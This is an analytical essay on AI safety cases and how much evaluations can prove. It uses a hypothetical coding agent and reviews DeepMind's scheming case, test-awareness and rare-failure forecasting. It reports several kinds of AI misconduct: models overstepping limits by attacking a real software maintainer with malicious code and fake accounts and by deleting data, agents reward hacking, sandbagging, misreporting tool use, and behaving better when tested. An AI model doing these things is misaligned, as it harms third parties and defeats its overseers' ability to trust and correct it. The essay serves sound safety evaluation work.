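*Affirmative safety* also treats poor understanding as a risk in itself. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and Feynman argued that their safe return did not guarantee the next flight would be safe. Similarly, if the coding agent sometimes deletes files for reasons nobody can explain, and backups have restored them each time, the company should treat the deletions as a warning rather than count the recoveries as a good record.

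Developers would therefore need evidence about how a model works and how they trained it, as well as what it does in tests. Feakins and colleagues complain that most AI safety cases start too late, with a finished model in which the developer could find nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft, which engineers trust because of careful decisions throughout the design, and not just because the aircraft didn't crash in test flights.

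The proposal's weakness is that nobody can yet measure a 1 in 100,000 risk of an AI-assisted biological weapon, so a regulator that insisted on a figure would probably receive an invented one.

### Unable, prevented or trustworthy

A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system can be relied on not to try to cause it.

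If an inability argument is right, nobody has to trust the safeguards. It needs capability tests in which the model doesn't refuse, strong elicitation, and tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to be able to do. The argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI had looked at past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required finding serious flaws, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It had a test for each of these three skills, and every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rely on this argument.

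OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model could carry out such attacks, and switched on the safeguards it had planned for models that can. Failing the tests had been decent evidence that a model was unable to attack, but passing them did not show that it could, because the tests were easier than real life. The simulated network, for example, had no defenders who might notice an intruder.

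It is harder to show that a model can't do a task when the test is only a proxy for that task. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently over long periods and therefore did not need certain other safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company based this on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Some safety researchers disagreed with OpenAI's interpretation. Failing a proxy test shows that a model can't do the real task only if the real task requires what the proxy measures.

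In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect inability arguments (that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm) to stop working for the most capable models. They point to the abilities that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face break-in.

The developer then has to rely on safeguards and show how often they fail in the complete product, under attack and over long sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives unusually good data on this for a coding agent. Claude Code used to ask users to approve individual commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. To find out whether users were paying attention, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and show each a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session.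 Only 13.6% refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Those testers were working on practice projects and may have been less careful than with their own code. Still, a safety case that relied on people reading permission requests would look very weak after this result. It would also get weaker as models improved, because better agents work for longer and request permission more often, and testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A more capable model may also act faster than people can respond, or write parts of the software that monitors it.

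The last argument is that the model would behave well even if it had the ability and opportunity to do harm. Supporting this requires consistent good behaviour in varied, realistic situations, and ideally some understanding of the model's internal workings. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. This is useful evidence about one situation but little evidence about others, and GPT-5.6 later wiped home directories through a quite different mistake.

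The argument is harder to support for more capable models, because they are better at recognising tests and could behave differently in them. Barrett and colleagues knew of no safety case that established that a model would behave well in every setting. Such a case would be very valuable to customers, who get the model but not its developer's internal controls.

### Testing with and without the safeguards

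A developer that relies on only one of these arguments may be tempted to run only the tests for that one. A team at the research organisation FAR.AI argues against this. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want companies to run capability evaluations before adding safety measures, run safeguard evaluations afterwards, and report both. The two results together suggest what kind of release is reasonable:

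| | With safeguards, it refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, no dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | Possibly safe for now, but the developer should fix the safeguards before it has a more capable model |
| **Without safeguards, dangerous ability found** | Possibly safe on the developer's own servers, if the weights stay secret and the safeguards hold up under attack | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

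Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These were relevant to weapons but mild enough that the models rarely refused. To test the safeguards, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. Another automated grader then judged whether each model had complied.

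OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A report on ability alone would have made the two models look equally risky. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got only 45% of the chemistry questions right but also complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests. A report on refusals alone would have made it look much like o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on the chemistry and refused about as often as o1 and Gemini.

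*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the paper on FAR.AI's website, sets the limits at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which puts GPT-4o in the worst box. The researchers call these limits arbitrary. If 80% were an acceptable chemistry score, GPT-4o would move up to the box for models that may be safe for now. Half of 39 requests is only about 20 answers, and knowing chemistry does not mean being able to make a weapon. The study is much better evidence for testing twice than for any verdict on GPT-4o.

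The estimate of knowledge was a reasonable substitute, because Meta's open Llama 3 models did about as well on multiple-choice questions after the researchers retrained them to stop refusing. A multiple-choice test would not work for every danger, because it cannot show whether a coding agent can break into a network.

A developer that can show its model is unable to help make a weapon should still test the safeguards meant to make it refuse, because the inability argument may expire within months. Bowen and colleagues call the opposite view appealing, since if tests exist only to support a safety case, testing can stop once a single case succeeds. They answer that developers also need to know whether their safeguards will work on the next model, which may well have the ability. Feakins and colleagues agree that this testing is needed, but they think the idea of stopping after one successful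 case misrepresents safety cases, because safety engineers go on checking a system until it leaves service.

### DeepMind's argument and its reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that Google had first released as "experimental". It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The argument was short:

1. To do severe harm by scheming, a model needs to be as good at acting secretly as the best humans. It also needs basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and how people oversee it, and can use those facts.
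2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it cannot do severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind supported the first step partly by comparing the model with employees. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. For the second step, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

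Six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. They published the results in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues). Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then wrote its own description of the system and listed ways it could cause harm. They checked each step of the logic, and asked whether each test result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, arguing as strongly as they could that DeepMind had not shown what it claimed. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review started and could comment on the reviewers' draft.

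The reviewers first had trouble working out what the claim meant. DeepMind had not said how bad "severe" harm was, so they chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind had also limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

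The reviewers then challenged the first step with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software installation caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Knight's loss is too small to meet the reviewers' own definition of severe, and neither accident involved scheming. But the CrowdStrike example seriously weakens the comparison with employees. If a careless engineer can cause that much harm under ordinary oversight, a scheming model might only need to make its sabotage look like carelessness.

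The evidence for the second step was narrower than the number of tests suggested, because nine of the eleven awareness tests checked much the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a settings file to finish its task. A model might also have failed because it was bad at using tools or was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities on these particular tests, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use.

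DeepMind had found many of the defeaters itself, including sandbagging and the chance that people would oversee an AI less closely than they would an employee. But it had not estimated how much risk the defeaters left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests that it mattered. But DeepMind's safety policy from later that year calls its approach to this kind of risk exploratory, so the safety case may have been a research exercise. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a real deployment decision, though they praised its clear structure and DeepMind's choice to publish the tests. That standard is rather harsh if the safety case was research, but if it informed a deployment decision, the gaps are serious. DeepMind could have resolved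 this by adding one sentence that said which decision the safety case was for.

### A safety case for the coding agent

The maker of the coding agent can avoid some of these problems by keeping its claim small. There is also a worked example to copy from. Barrett and colleagues invented a robotics company that wants to use a coding agent to write its robots' software. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one injury. The team divided this allowance among the causes:

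1 in 20,000 (human malice) + 1 in 40,000 (honest mistakes) + 1 in 40,000 (scheming) = 1 in 10,000

Our company's top claim could read: "Over the next three months, the agent will take an unapproved destructive action in at most 1 in 100,000 customer sessions." An action is destructive if it deletes or overwrites something that the product cannot fully restore within an hour. It is approved only if the customer asked for it in their own words. If clicking to approve a permission request were enough, the company could meet its claim by having the agent ask permission for everything, since users approve nearly every request. Some sessions will still need a judge, because a customer who types "clean the folder" may not expect to lose a week of unsaved changes.

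The claim covers one fixed version of the model, the automatic check and the permission settings, with the sandbox on, for customers working on their own software projects. Any change to these conditions invalidates the claim until the company repeats the affected tests.

The company can use real incidents to list what could go wrong. Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour, which includes trying to restructure a live database and deleting branches of shared code after misreading an instruction. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to modify any existing code but changed core configuration files and left the system unable to start.

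The company can't argue that its agent is unable to delete files, because customers need it to delete them. The company has to rely mainly on safeguards, and to a lesser extent on the agent's good behaviour. The figures here are illustrative, and the 89% comes from Anthropic's study.

| Step in the argument | Cases per 100,000 sessions | Evidence needed | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts an unapproved destructive action | 200 attempts | Logs from monitored internal use, and tests with vague instructions | Customers set longer or vaguer tasks than the testers did |
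| An automatic check blocks 89% of attempts | 22 get through | Dangerous commands hidden in realistic sessions, and attacks by outside testers | The agent puts the deletion inside a script that the check does not read |
| Automatic backups can undo 97% of the rest | 0.66 do lasting damage | Practice restorations on copies of real projects | The agent deletes the backups, or changes a remote database that they do not cover |
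| Instructions planted by outsiders rarely succeed | At most 0.34 do lasting damage | Attacks designed for this product | An attacker finds a method that works and shares it |

The total is exactly 1 in 100,000, which leaves no margin. If 100 in every 100,000 sessions contain planted instructions, the limit allows at most about 1 in 300 of them to succeed. Outside testers made 720 such attempts against Claude Code with the automatic check on, and none succeeded. This result is encouraging, but the attackers in the fourth row will change their methods once the product is on sale.

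The multiplication in the first three rows assumes that the backups work as well on the actions the check misses as on any others, which may not be true. If remote databases confuse both the check and the backups, the backups might fail for 20% of the missed actions instead of 3%, and lasting damage would rise to 4.4 cases per 100,000 sessions. In Anthropic's study, testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. The numbers are small, but the commands that got past the check also seem to have been harder for people to spot.

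Even if every figure is right, the company still has to argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. With a million sessions a day, about ten would end in a lasting loss.

It also lacks most of the evidence, since Anthropic's figure is for a different product. Most of the evidence in the robotics team's safety case is also marked "to be gathered", and nobody had worked out why 1 in 10,000 was the right target. The team therefore used the case to decide whether to pay for more safeguards and tests, rather than whether to use the agent. The coding agent's maker could likewise use its draft to justify a small monitored trial that would replace the guesses in the table with measurements.

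### Bias and paperwork

A company that wants to launch a product starts its safety case from the conclusion it hopes for, so it is likely to notice the evidence that fits. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar criticism. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

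Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. The people writing it list the hazards first, try to remove or reduce each one throughout development, and base the argument on what they learn. This answers part of the complaint, but they still work for a company that wants to launch the system. Collecting evidence without a stated claim is also risky, because the company can decide afterwards what the evidence shows.

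DeepMind's reviewers dealt with bias more directly, by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of the dangers before reading the developer's. A company could ask a few of its own engineers to make the case against deployment, though outsiders would find it easier to keep pressing that case.

Safety engineers call the paperwork problem "paper safety", and the Nimrod crash is the best-known warning about it. Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers risk the same problem if they write a safety case once, just before release. They recommend starting the case early in development and revising it until the system leaves service. That would help with a product that changes every few weeks, but it isn't a complete answer. The Nimrod's safety cases came from the same tradition that Feakins and colleagues recommend, and a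 company can update a document regularly without anybody reading it.

A model can now write a long, plausible safety case in an afternoon, so a good document no longer shows that anyone at the company understands the product. Barrett and colleagues would therefore test whether the person who makes the decision can explain the safety case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They designed such tests for their robotics company but have not tried them on anyone.

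For the coding agent, an examiner could ask the chief executive what happens if the backup service stops during a session. The executive might reasonably pass the question to an engineer. If the engineer doesn't know either, the company has found another defeater.

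## How much can a set of tests prove?

The maker of the coding agent wants to claim that the agent takes an unapproved destructive action in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions. So far the maker has run 2,000 practice sessions and nothing has gone wrong, but that record supports only a much weaker claim.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent fails in any one session. Suppose also that the sessions are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that one session goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains solves:

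(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, after 2,000 sessions without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in at most 3 sessions in 2,000, or 1 in 667. That is 150 times the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000. To support its claim, the company needs 300,000 sessions without a failure.

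By the same rule, the 720 planted instructions that all failed against Claude Code show a success rate of at most 1 in 240. The coding agent's safety case requires a rate of at most about 1 in 300, so even if the result carried over perfectly to the new product, the company would need about 900 failed attacks.

"95% confidence" means that an agent exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean run. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is within the limit, though people often read it that way. Even an agent ten times better than the limit, failing once in a million sessions, would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000. The company could allow for this by choosing a longer test beforehand, since about 474,000 sessions with one failure, or 630,000 with two, support the same limit. If it fixes a fault partway through, it has to start counting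 again, because the earlier sessions tested a different product.

At 10 million sessions a day, an agent exactly at the limit would still fail 100 times a day.

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years.

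Software is easier to test in this respect. The coding agent's maker can run thousands of copies at once and might finish 300,000 sessions in a weekend. But it has to invent those sessions, whereas the cars would be driving on real roads.

### Why real tests prove less

Suppose the company writes 300 tasks and runs each one 1,000 times. If the agent's failures depend mostly on the task, the thousandth run of the same task adds very little. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

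effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how similar runs of the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300,000 sessions provide about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. The company can then claim a limit of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times weaker than it thought.

Agents that work together depend on one another even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Some agents could see how others had cheated on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If a customer runs fifty copies of the coding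 agent on the same files, one copy's bad behaviour could therefore spread to the others.

A set of tests also proves less if some failures go unnoticed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a study of models cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, which used an automated monitor to read what each model had done. It warned that the monitor might miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher than reported. If the coding agent's maker has a judge that catches 80% of failures, its 300,000 apparently clean sessions support a limit of 1 in 80,000, which is not quite enough.

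Running more practice sessions doesn't make them more like customers' work, so the rule of three still gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for sessions like the practice ones.

The tested version may also differ from the released one. The biology scores for Mythos 5.1, for example, came from an earlier snapshot. A released model's failure rate doesn't stay steady either. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation.

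The calculation is least reliable against attackers, because they look for failures on purpose. The security startup Gray Swan runs public contests with cash prizes for getting past models' safeguards. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, so a company that had hired a few of the others to test its model would have found no failures.

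Attacks on GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. By the rule of three, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has a 95% chance of at least one success, and one who learns from each failure will probably do better. Attackers can also reuse methods that worked on other models. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of successful attacks on one model also work on others, and argues that testing against a fixed list of attacks creates a false sense of security.

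### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Anthropic and other institutions, tries to get more from each question by measuring how close the model came to failing. It defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that the model gives the harmful answer on any one run. A model might refuse a question 99 times in 100 and answer it once, and a single run would usually miss the harmful answer.

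A larger sample of questions will usually contain a worse one than a small sample does, and the researchers found that the worst question gets worse in a fairly regular way as the sample grows. Let Q be the elicitation probability that only 1 question in n exceeds. The score −ln(−ln Q) rises roughly linearly with ln n. The researchers fitted a line to the ten worst questions in a small test and extended it to larger n.

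Each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, which is two-thirds in this made-up example.

| Number of questions | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |

The team tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, it underestimated the worst question's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a developer too confident.

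A small risk on each question also becomes a large one over many questions. If a model receives 100,000 questions and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

For the coding agent, the company could run each of 1,000 vague instructions 100 times. If "tidy up this project" led to a wrongful deletion in two of the 100 runs, the company would have found a fault that a single run of each instruction would probably have missed. The forecast would be too rough to support the company's claim, because it could be off by a factor of ten, so a promised rate of 1 in 100,000 could really be 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later questions would be of the same kind as the tested ones. They did not study attackers who change their questions in response to the model, and they never forecast more than about a thousandfold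 beyond their sample.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI deal more directly with the difference between tests and real use. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. They count how often the new model misbehaves in these replies and use that to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, they make the same count on real conversations to check the forecast.

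OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) replayed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 comparisons, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. When a rate changed by at least half, the replay usually predicted whether it would go up or down. On the kinds of misbehaviour where the researchers could compare the replay with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

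The replay did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were no better overall than this baseline, which was often nearly right because many rates had barely changed. The replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had moved, and those are the cases a developer most needs to know about.

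The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they expect to be able to fix.

Suppose the coding agent's maker used this method and forecast 1 failure in 150,000 sessions. If the forecast were too low by the typical factor, the true rate would be 1 in 100,000, which is the limit. An error as large as the worst one would put the true rate at about 1 in 7,000.

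Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots. An agent can delete files and contact other machines, so a replay on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time. With all the available aids, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. OpenAI tested this with roughly 120,000 sessions from its own employees. If the coding agent's maker replayed that many sessions and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 40,000 on the failure rate.

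The method can't reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything less common than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method also relies on old conversations resembling new ones. If the coding agent gains a new tool, customers will give it tasks that appear nowhere in the logs.

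### When the test gets too little out of the model

A low score on a capability evaluation is reassuring, but testers can get one by not trying very hard. Suppose the coding agent's model can write a working exploit in 2% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one.

Test results also depend on how much computing power an agent is allowed to use, which most tests cap. UK AISI reports in a 2026 summary, part of its *Updates on AISI's work*, that raising this cap changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast the best models appear to be improving. A one-hour test shows only what the model can do in an hour, but a well-funded attacker may let it run for a week.

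*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to check whether a low score comes from a lack of ability, refusals or sandbagging. It also recommends asking the same thing in several ways, because a model may fail with one wording and succeed with another. The advice is sensible, but it includes no criterion for when to stop testing. A developer can show that a model has a capability by giving one good example, but to argue that the model lacks it, the developer has to describe how much effort went into the test and explain why an attacker wouldn't try harder.

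The rule of three does not fix this. After 300,000 failed attempts with a weak method, the company would know that the weak method very rarely works, but not whether a stronger method would.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and conventional tests are easy to recognise.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". When the tests were replayed conversations, it labelled only 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

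A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In tests of whether the model would behave as intended, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2–26.8% of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% in real use. OpenAI says this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of some behaviour tests.

The statistics can be badly wrong if the coding agent can tell when it is being tested. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of them, only 3,000 of the company's 300,000 clean sessions show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Running more sessions of the same kind would be a slow and expensive way to lower that limit, and making the sessions harder to recognise would help much more.

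In April 2026 UK AISI reported on tests that placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI asked readers to interpret the results cautiously, partly because models are increasingly aware of being tested and partly because the tests covered few kinds of bad behaviour. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company during a cybersecurity test. This was a different kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't contradict the sabotage result, but it does show that the result didn't establish that Opus 4.7 would behave well in general.

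### Replaying the UK incident

That July, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The Institute says no real-world harm resulted.

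Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The conditions were also unusual, because the agents had internet access and no cyber filters. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they had attacked real targets.

The Institute then investigated why the model had behaved this way and published the results in October as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation, so that no real person was at risk, and ran models through it again. They varied what the model knew about its target, read its reasoning, and asked it separately which actions were within the scope of its task.

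In the replay, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). When asked directly, the model often said such an attack would harm real people, but it frequently attacked anyway. The team found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

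These results are hard to interpret, because the replay was a simulation and the model may not have believed what it read. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still count bad behaviour as important evidence when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the same reasoning had led the model to attack a real maintainer, and a safeguard is poor if it works only when the model correctly guesses whether a situation is real.

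Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In its September assessment of the four earlier incidents, Anthropic had found that biased reasoning was decreasing across its released models, which gives some support to the training explanation. Both explanations could be partly true. To separate them, testers would need a replay that newer models don't recognise as a test. They couldn't confirm this just by checking that a model doesn't mention being tested, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

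The coding agent's maker would face the same difficulty with an improved version. If wrongful deletions fell from eight to two per 10,000 test sessions while the agent's mentions of being tested doubled, the company could report the drop but shouldn't promise customers the same improvement.

### What a cheating rate means

In December 2026 Gray Swan published figures that look like the failure rates a buyer would want. They measure how often an agent cheats, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work or crossing a boundary it should respect. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case that could easily have involved our coding agent. An agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes of data that another team was still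 using.

Gray Swan averages each figure over 25 scenarios, giving every scenario equal weight, but customers don't divide their work evenly among those scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as an agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs of every scenario. A customer whose tasks all resembled the one bad scenario could expect cheating in about 20% of runs with the first agent and about 0.8% with the second.

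The average therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model cheats outside the test. If the same rate held in everyday use, 10 million sessions a day with GPT-6.2 Astra would produce 80,000 cases of cheating a day. The real number could be much lower if most everyday tasks offer little opportunity to cheat, or higher if customers set longer and more confusing tasks.

The figures do support a comparison on these scenarios. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is so large that another reasonable set of tasks would probably put the two models in the same order. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is far too small to predict their order on other tasks. The company's name alone is also a poor guide for buyers, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%.

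The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that the scores also matter for more serious work. This is reasonable as a warning, because an agent that tampers with a scoring program to finish a trivial job gives its owner good reason to keep it away from a hospital's servers. A low score is less informative. An agent may leave a scoring program alone and still delete the wrong database, and 25 scenarios can't cover everything a customer might ask it to do.

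## What should a public safety claim state?

The maker of the coding agent wants to say on its website that the agent "has been demonstrated to be safe." A customer could not tell from this which version the company tested, what harm it looked for or how much risk it accepted. Frontier developers publish far more than this about their models, but outside reviewers keep finding that the same facts are missing.

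### What reviewers find missing

The most detailed review covers safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for managing severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each company from 0 to 100% on every criterion and published their reasons for each mark. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%.

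Marks were especially low for proof that safeguards are good enough. No company got more than 25% for showing that its protections against misuse met its own threshold. None got more than 10% for stating that threshold as a number, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Amazon got the highest mark for proof of security against theft, 50%, because it verifies some of its measures mathematically.

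No company stated its risk tolerance as both a severity and a probability of harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

Stelling and colleagues scored what the policies promise, so a careful company with a thin document scores low, and they deliberately set the standard above any company's current practice. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored. The most useful figure is probably 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. That is three times the median, so much of what each company leaves out is already in a competitor's document.

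The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Institute found that even the more complete safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. It could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

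The reviewers chose their own weights, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The Institute also campaigns for stricter rules. Still, SaferAI used a quite different method and made the same complaint about thresholds.

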